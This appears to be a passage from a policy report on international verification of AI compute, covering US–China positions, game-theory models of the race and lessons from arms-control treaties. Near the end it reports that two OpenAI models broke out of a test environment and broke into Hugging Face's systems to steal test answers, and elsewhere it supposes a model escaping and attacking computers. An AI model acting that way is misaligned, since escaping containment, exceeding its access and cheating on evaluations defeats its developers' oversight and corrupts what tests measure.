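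Voting rules can reduce the danger. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal votes to environmental, social and economic groups, so companies cannot outvote the other two. Trager and colleagues' design also keeps the certifying body at a distance from companies by having it assess governments instead. A company could still capture its national regulator, but auditors from other countries could notice. Companies would still have an advantage in knowledge. Paying independent experts to take part would remedy that, but Roberts and Ziosi found few grants for this purpose.

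### If China and the West write different standards

China is not a member of the network of AI institutes. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference. The United States treats standards partly as a contest, and NIST's presentation lists countering adversaries' influence among the aims of its standards work.

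The two sides could also disagree on what to regulate. The EU's AI Act relies on a compute threshold, while the World Internet Conference report defines frontier AI by its capabilities alone. A model trained with a lot of compute but without frontier capabilities might therefore need approval in Europe but not under a standard based on the report. If each bloc issued its own certificates, a developer refused by one could apply to the other.

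But the proposals overlap in content more than the politics suggests. The same report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before release, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down, which is close to what OpenAI and the Australian government propose. China and the United States both vote in SC 42, so they already have a place to agree on definitions and measurement methods.

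Countries could agree on minimum standards without adopting identical rules. Under ICAO, each country accepts a common minimum and may demand more from aircraft that enter its airspace. An AI body could likewise start with minimum rules on how to count training compute, what to report after an incident and how quickly. It would be harder to agree on how to secure model weights, since each side would be helping the other protect its models from spies. Trager and colleagues expect some governments to recommend a standard without revealing the technical reasons for it, and others would then have to decide whether to trust it.

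## Would the United States and China accept such a body?

The two countries that lead in frontier AI take opposite public positions on global governance. The Trump administration rejects any global regulator of AI. The Chinese government supports a global framework under the United Nations, but has not publicly offered to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres or to limit its own training runs.

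### The American position

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Arab News reported that Trump said the government would encourage AI and monitor it through the Department of Justice.

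The Security Council met on AI the next day. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, called AI's dangers "real and imminent". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or create new global structures. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". Kratsios accepted international dialogue and the sharing of best practices, but wanted each country to make its own laws.

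The United States coordinates chip policy with other governments when it leads the group and chooses the members. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, which aims to make supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* reports that the European Union joined in June and that Taiwan takes part without signing. It also notes that the declaration does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would.

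On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including South Korea, Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. The text, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), reaffirms cooperation on keeping sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control" and provides for working groups, including one on supply-chain security.

Pax Silica already includes the other governments whose consent a factory-based chip registry would need first: South Korea, Taiwan and, through the EU, the Netherlands. Washington would probably accept an international record of exported chips much more readily than foreign inspections of American data centres. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would be even harder for Washington to accept, because it gives China the same veto as the United States.

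### The Chinese position

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the same Council session that states should form "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", The Irish Times reports. According to *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), an account of the speech by the state news agency Xinhua, Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel, developing countries to have more say, and humans to keep the final decision in military uses of AI. He also attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology, apparently meaning Pax Silica.

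Fu returned to the subject at the Council on 24 November. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and warned against "erecting technological barriers". He also opposed using a technological advantage to interfere in other states' internal affairs.

This is support for a global framework, but not necessarily for one with inspectors. If the framework needed consensus, any state, including China, could block a rule it disliked. Governments often cite sovereignty and non-interference when they refuse intrusive inspections. In Xinhua's accounts of the two speeches, Fu does not mention inspections, chip declarations or limits on training.

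China did not sign the Finland–Norway Call, even though the Call proposes an institution created through the UN. One possible reason is that it would also require companies to undergo testing by independent evaluators.

China has put more effort into an organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Besides China, the founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. The United States is not a member. In September, Fu invited more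 countries to join.

WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation on AI and to make it beneficial, safe and fair. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these would require a member to declare its chips. Supporting open source could work against a compute treaty, since nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

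Some other countries do not treat WAICO and Pax Silica as rival camps. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) also lists Finland and Norway as Pax Silica members. Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration less than two months after proposing a UN convention.

It is hard to tell how far China would go, because American opposition has left its offer untested. Beijing risks little by supporting a global framework while Washington is certain to block one. A better test would be a small exchange in which each country let the other's inspectors count the chips in one data centre.

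### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024, but the talks then stopped for two years, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Since then, the two countries' leaders have reached several understandings, some in writing and some known only from remarks to the press.

| When | What they agreed | How it is known |
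|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Announced after the Biden–Xi meeting |
| May 2026, Beijing | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | China's Foreign Ministry confirmed it |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | Written statements from both governments |
| September 2026, Washington | They will sign a memorandum on military crisis communications | Written Chinese statement |
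| November 2026, Shenzhen | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remarks |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in any major military operation | An interview with the US treasury secretary |

China made such a statement for the first time in the Lima understanding, as KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes.

The September commitments are the most concrete. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which says the dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The fact sheet gives the incident channel one sentence. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using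 it or what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese model escaped from a test and attacked only Chinese computers, the announcement would not oblige Beijing to report it.

The November understandings are vaguer. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Voice of America did not find this agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi spoke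 more generally of keeping AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

None of these announcements limits chips or training runs, provides for inspections, or gives an international body a role. The dialogue is unlikely to produce such measures soon. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that it should aim for regular contact between technical experts rather than trading concessions. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a practical obstacle is that neither government has an institution with both the ability to test models and authority over national security and diplomacy. Talks on compute would also need people who understand chip factories.

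The incident channel resembles the first stage that Scher and colleagues expect on the way to a treaty, but two governments can also want such a channel because they intend to keep racing and fear an accident.

### Why each side might refuse

Trump explained his reluctance to reporters at the end of Xi's visit in September. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, and put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. With a lead that short, a rival could catch up by secretly violating an agreement for a year while American companies paused.

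Which country would lose more depends on the kind of limit. More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, while Epoch AI attributes less than 6% to Chinese companies. If the treaty capped every training run at 10^24 FLOP, both countries could reach the cap with a tiny share of their chips. The United States would lose most of its advantage in training, though it could still run far more copies of finished models. If the treaty instead froze the number of chips, China would be agreeing to stay behind the United States by roughly twelve to one.

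A compromise might let China add chips up to an agreed ceiling while the United States held its own total steady. That would narrow the American lead, but Trump told the General Assembly that America was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way.

American export controls have a similar problem. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) say such curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent's remarks partly support this view. He said China was ordering few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

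Export controls may help the United States keep its lead, but each new Chinese chip factory would make a later treaty harder to verify. Washington could offer China better chips in return for inspections, but the offer will be worth less as Chinese chips improve. If the United States sold the chips first and the talks then failed, it would have strengthened its rival without getting inspections in return. The two countries also have no obvious forum for negotiating such a deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says that their new Board of Trade appears to leave advanced chips, AI and export controls out of its talks.

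An honest Chinese declaration would also have to include smuggled chips. Serial numbers could reveal who had supplied them, and the United States might prosecute those people. The treaty would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a deadline.

Both sides fear espionage, but American companies have more to lose, because an inspector who learned a new training method could help a competitor partly catch up. The United States is trying to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips even in third countries, so it is very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. China has reason to hide how much it depends on foreign chips and where its best ones are. After its dispute with Nvidia over back doors, it is also unlikely to trust American monitoring equipment.

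Military use is the subject the two leaders have said they agree on, but their understanding would do little for compute governance. It concerns who decides to start an operation, so either country could follow it while training the most powerful military model in the world. It is also very hard to verify, since an inspector can count chips but cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's advice or approved it in two seconds.

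### The race as a game

Game theory can help show whether these obstacles could be overcome. In a simple model, each country chooses either to restrain its frontier AI or to race. In the table, the first number is the result for the United States and the second is the result for China. Higher numbers are better, and the values are only illustrative.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
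| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The AI race between the United States and China can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether the other races or holds back, so both race, even though both would do better if both held back. Promises alone cannot solve this, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

Now suppose both governments come to believe that racing could produce an AI nobody can control. Suppose also that if either country races, each faces an expected loss of L from that danger. Setting L = 3 and subtracting it from both countries' payoffs in every outcome except mutual restraint gives a different game.

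| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

The United States now does better by restraining itself if China does the same (3 rather than 2), but it still does better by racing if China races (−2 rather than −3). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either may leave to catch a hare alone. Each should wait for the stag only if he trusts the other to wait. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once L is greater than 2.

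Verification helps in a stag hunt even if there are no penalties, because it gives each side a reason to trust the other. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice when

chance that the other side restrains itself > 1 ÷ (L − 1)

The more both governments fear losing control, the less they need to trust each other. For L = 3, each must think the other is more likely than not to show restraint. For L = 6, a 20% chance is enough.

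This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer added a loss of 3, a government facing a rival that raced would get −3 by holding back and −5 by joining in, so holding back would be better whatever the rival did. In practice, a government may reason that the danger exists anyway once its rival is racing, so it might as well try to win.

Both governments also have to see the danger. In his UN speech, Trump dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all" and said that whoever won superintelligence would win. That view puts L close to zero, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Even if Xi saw a stag hunt, China's best response would be to race if it were certain that America would. Fear can also make a government less willing to accept limits if it fears its rival's AI more than its own. Bessent, for example, argues that American companies must keep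 their lead because it is the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

### When would cheating pay?

If the two countries did sign a treaty, each would still ask what it could gain by breaking it. Suppose that cheating is worth 3 if nobody detects it and costs 10 if somebody does, and that compliance is worth 0. If p is the chance of detection, the expected value of cheating is

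3 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 3 − 13p

This is negative when p is more than 3/13, or about 23%, so inspectors would not need to catch every violation. Three independent methods, each with a 10% chance of detecting a given violation, would together catch it 27% of the time (1 − 0.9^3), which is just enough.

The threshold is sensitive to the other two numbers. Complying is the better choice when p is greater than the gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from being caught. If allies or a Security Council veto protected the cheater, so that it lost only 2 if caught, the chance of detection would have to be above 60%. If instead a government believed that a secret project could give it a decisive advantage over every rival, and valued that at 30, the chance of detection would have to be above 75%. Deterrence depends on what the government believes, even if that belief is mistaken.

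False accusations also raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If a compliant state had a 10% chance of being wrongly punished, it would expect to lose 1 by obeying, and the chance of catching cheats would have to exceed 4/13, or about 31%. Inspectors who accused states readily to catch more violations could therefore weaken the reason to comply.

The model also leaves out time. A large data centre could finish a forbidden training run in a month, and a government that had gained a powerful AI system by then might no longer fear the penalty. The model also doesn't specify who would impose a penalty of 10 on the United States or China. The other members could cut off China's supply of foreign chips, but American export controls have already removed much of that leverage, and the members have even less leverage over the United States.

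Finally, a state is made up of many actors whose interests can differ. A company or an intelligence agency might break the treaty without the leader's knowledge, and a president may care more about the next election than about how the country fares over 20 years. But leaders who expect to deal with each other for many years have more reason to cooperate than they would in a single round of the game, because breaking a promise now would lose them later agreements.

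### What could change their positions?

The American companies building frontier AI now say they want more international control than their government wants. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) renewed OpenAI's call for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts. It said one of the organisation's goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

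More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in late July, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option.

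At the Security Council in September, Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification, international incident reports and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). These requests are more specific than the earlier statements, but they are far from an offer to register chips or accept a cap on training.

The companies may be acting out of self-interest. A shared slowdown would protect the leaders from being overtaken, and rules based on their existing practices could keep out new competitors. Calling for an international body also carries little risk for them while the American government opposes one. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in the week before the Council session, after calling for frontier development to be paced.

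The releases are weaker evidence than they look, because a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would also race because its rivals do, while asking for rules that would stop them all. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, although Altman told the Council that OpenAI had done so before and would again. A better test is whether the companies support measures that would burden them now, such as declaring all their chips or paying for outside inspections. Their proposal could be right even if it is self-interested, but self-interest is a good reason not to let them write the rules.

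Failures to contain AI models could do more to change governments' minds, because they raise the expected loss from racing. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement came after two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Trump still rejected global control two months later. Shifting the American position may take an incident that harms the public and that neither government can blame on the other. Even then, the immediate response could be national, like the American order that took Anthropic's strongest models offline.

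The new Congress could move American policy partway toward accepting such a body. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* says strong AI legislation has become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. If he vetoed it, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

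Congress could pay for verification research or require American companies to declare their own chips. That requirement would make American proposals more credible in Beijing, because the rules would no longer apply only to exports. But only the president can negotiate a treaty, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. If algorithms improve at the rate of Ho's best guess, a given capability would by then need a hundredth of the compute it needs when the new Congress first meets.

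## What do nuclear, chemical and other treaties show?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to some inspections during the Cold War despite their deep distrust of each other. Treaties from that period and later are the best available evidence of what a compute treaty could achieve. The nuclear regime combines the Non-Proliferation Treaty with inspections by the IAEA. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects private factories. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states coordinate their export rules for arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

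| Regime | What it controls | How easily others can see it | Who inspects | After a breach | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them | Reactors are obvious, but states have hidden enrichment plants | IAEA | The IAEA's board reports the state to the Security Council | 24 years from the first plan to the treaty, and 27 more until inspectors got wider rights to look for hidden work |
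| Chemical | Chemical weapons, and the industrial chemicals used to make them | Poorly, because a weapons plant can resemble an ordinary factory | OPCW | Loss of voting rights, or referral to the UN | 17 years from the first working group |
| Biological | Germs and toxins held for use as weapons | Very poorly, because a small laboratory is enough | Nobody | A complaint to the Security Council | About 6 years |
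| Wassenaar | Exports of arms and listed dual-use goods | Only through each member's own licensing records | Nobody | No penalty | About 2 years |
| AI chips | No treaty yet. Proposals cover chips and large training runs | Large data centres are visible, but small ones and the work inside are not | Nobody | National export controls only | Negotiations have not begun |

States set up the biological and Wassenaar regimes quickly largely because neither one lets foreigners inspect anything. The nuclear and chemical regimes took decades.

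### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The authority would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No state would be able to use a veto to escape punishment for a violation.

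The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons before discussing controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto. Each side asked the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to admit inspectors and give up their own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to check that the Soviets were not building a bomb in secret. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

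A compute treaty would face the same dispute over the order of steps, since the United States has most of the chips and China would be opening its sites to inspection while it is behind. The joint international laboratory that Bilge and Miotti propose also resembles Baruch's plan for an international authority. The present case is harder because the United States offered in 1946 to give up its advantage eventually, and Trump has made no such offer.

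In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed something much smaller, an agency to promote and monitor the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. States founded the IAEA in 1957. It had no general right to inspect, and at first it checked only the reactors and materials that states placed under its supervision, often because a supplier required them to.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty changed that when it took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material, in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Accascina is right that the agency began work only four years after it looked impossible, but the treaty that made inspections general took another 13 years.

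### Counting uranium and counting chips

The IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Before the attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* also gives a figure of ten weapons.

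Operators keep accounts of their material, and inspectors check them by a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the nuclear material a plant has on record and the amount measured is rarely zero, because nobody can measure powders and liquids exactly. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 1% cannot account for 80 kg, which is enough for ten bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore also uses cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved material between measurements.

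Chips are easier to count than uranium, since an inspector can know that a room holds exactly 10,000 of them. But uranium has to leave the declared stock before it can go into a bomb, so a count can reveal the theft. Someone can use chips for a forbidden training run without removing them from their racks. Counting would therefore reveal only stolen chips, and inspectors would need the other methods for checking data centres to learn how the chips had been used.

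A treaty could still define a significant quantity of compute as the number of chips that could complete a forbidden run between two checks:

chips = forbidden FLOP ÷ (seconds between checks × 10^15 × 0.4)

About 96,000 H100s could reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP in the 30 days between monthly checks. If checks were yearly, about 8,000 could reach it. Under the cap of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors checking monthly would have to account for every group of about 960.

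The figure of 96,000 H100s would fall as algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, as in Ho's best guess, it would be 9,600 after one year and 960 after two. A compute agency would have to keep tightening its inspections to detect the same danger. The IAEA, by contrast, has kept its figure of 8 kg of plutonium for decades, because physics sets the amount a bomb needs.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

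Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, where they found the declared fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had no practical right to enter those buildings, because their routine work was to check declared material at agreed points.

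The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council sent inspectors who could go anywhere. That June, acting on intelligence, they photographed lorries removing enrichment machines from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The machines used an electromagnetic method that the United States had abandoned after the 1940s, which is one reason foreign analysts had not looked for it. A search for hidden AI projects could fail the same way if inspectors looked only for the kind of data centre that American companies build.

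In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can add to its ordinary inspection arrangements. The state then has to declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment parts. Inspectors can ask to visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site, and can swab for traces of nuclear material. The IAEA used this kind of access to find man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran in 2019 and 2020. A hidden data centre would leave no such trace once the chips were gone.

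The protocol is voluntary, and many states have been slow to accept it. At the end of 2024, 182 states had full inspection agreements, and 137 of them also had the protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states, meaning it had found no sign of undeclared work there. For most of the others, it could confirm peaceful use only of the material they had declared. The nuclear regime gained the right to visit undeclared sites only after 27 years and a war, and coverage is still incomplete. A compute treaty should therefore include that right from the start.

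### What nuclear inspections cost

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million is for the running costs of verification. That is about €57,000 per field verification, including laboratory work and equipment.

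The IAEA's verification budget is small by the standards of AI, enough to buy only about 6,000 H100s. Its inspectors cover more than 1,300 sites, which is about the upper end of the 2023 estimate for the number of data centres above 10 megawatts. An inspectorate of about the same size could therefore probably visit every large data centre in the world.

Even so, governments keep the agency short of money. For 2026 and 2027 they refused to raise its budget in line with prices, a cut of 3.8% a year from the agency's proposal, although it is responsible for more nuclear material than ever. It also needs voluntary contributions to pay for another €159.4 million of planned activities in 2026. AI data centres are multiplying much faster than reactors, so a compute agency with a frozen budget would soon fall behind. A fee on each registered chip would avoid this, because the compute agency's income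 would grow with its work.

### Chemical inspections, routine and on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and by July 2023 its implementing body, the OPCW, had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The OPCW also inspects private companies, because many ordinary industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. States declare the relevant plants, and inspectors visit a selection each year. Before the Covid-19 pandemic they made 241 visits a year. The OPCW planned only 210 for 2026, and India's delegation urged it in *Agenda Item 13* (2025) to return to 241 in 2027.

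Chemical companies, like AI companies, have trade secrets, and they have been subject to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention for almost 30 years. Their experience is better evidence for AI than the nuclear industry's, since the IAEA deals mostly with heavily regulated power companies. But an inspector at a chemical plant can often test a sample for a banned substance without learning how the company makes its products, and nobody yet has a way to check an AI training run that reveals so little.

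The convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. On paper, this is the strongest inspection right in any global arms treaty. OPCW staff have to stay ready to carry out such an inspection, according to the organisation's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), but no state has ever requested one.

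A challenge is a public accusation, which probably explains why states avoid making one. The accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect a challenge in return. The OPCW (2025) says its staff may not begin an investigation themselves, and that only member states can act on credible allegations. A compute agency could avoid much of this problem by inspecting some undeclared buildings chosen at random every year, so that a visit would not imply guilt.

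The details would also need changing. The inspected state can wait up to about five days after the first notice before letting inspectors in. In five days, 100,000 H100s could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, 17 times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. The state may also cover equipment and log off its computers before the inspectors enter, to protect its secrets. This is sensible at a chemical plant, but at a data centre it would hide what the inspectors need to check.

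Syria shows how much a state can hide with a false declaration. It joined the convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but continued to use chemical weapons. Members took away its voting rights in April 2021, according to FDD (2025), an American think tank. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors search more widely. The OPCW (2026) reports that more than 100 places may have been part of the programme, and that its staff had visited 20 of them after a year of work.

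### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, relied on rivals trusting each other's promises, and the Soviet Union broke its promise. It had helped to write the treaty and signed it in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a germ weapons programme and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other members could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

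A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed the scale of the programme to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Pasechnik's disclosure supports the case for whistleblower programmes, but the secret had lasted some 15 years, and a hidden AI project might need only months of secrecy. The absence of inspectors also hurt members that complied. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials believed it continued in secret, and the United States had no agreed way to prove it had stopped.

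Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its drug and defence industries. American AI companies could make the same arguments against a compute treaty, and with today's verification methods they would have a reasonable case.

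### An export club without a veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies controlled sales to communist countries. Any member of CoCom could veto another's proposed export of listed goods. Despite this veto power, a Japanese and a Norwegian firm used false paperwork in the 1980s to sell machines for making quieter submarine propellers to the Soviet navy.

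When Wassenaar began work in 1996, its members kept common lists but dropped the veto. Each government decides on its own exports. If one member refuses a sale of certain sensitive goods, another may approve essentially the same sale and need only tell the others afterwards. ASML's most advanced machines are on the list, for example, but the Dutch government alone decided whether to allow their sale to China. It withheld the licence in 2019, after the Trump administration pressed it to.

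The Wassenaar Arrangement would be poorly suited to chip controls. China and Taiwan are not members, Russia is, and all members must agree to changes to its control lists. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members have found it so hard to agree on updates that several have introduced matching national controls on chip technology instead. The arrangement does show that governments can agree on technical definitions of dual-use goods, and a chip registry would need such definitions too.

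### What happens after a breach

The nuclear regime has the clearest procedure for dealing with a violation. Inspectors report what they found or what the state would not let them see. The IAEA's board of 35 countries decides whether this amounts to non-compliance and, if so, reports it to the Security Council. The Council can then order sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them. At any stage, the accused state can leave the treaty with three months' notice.

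#### North Korea

Inspectors caught North Korea breaking its nuclear commitments, but other countries failed to make it comply. In 1992, soon after inspections began, samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The IAEA asked to see two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach and referred it to the Security Council, which only asked it to reconsider leaving.

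North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 over evidence of a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors and, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026), announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003. It claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice because its earlier notice still counted.

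The Security Council first imposed sanctions for North Korea's nuclear programme in October 2006, thirteen years after the first referral, when the country had already tested a bomb. Sanctions have made North Korea poorer, but it has tested five more bombs. In 2024 Russia used its veto to disband the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

#### Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposed several rounds of sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspections in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from that deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year.

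Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, permanent members of the UN Security Council could not use their veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If a participating state complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China do not recognise them. A compute treaty could similarly stop chip deliveries automatically after a finding of non-compliance, unless members voted to resume them. This would work better against countries that import their chips than against the United States or China.

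The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because Iran had not explained the uranium particles at the undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran stopped cooperating and has since kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In February 2026 it told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections legally untenable, according to an IAEA report (2026).

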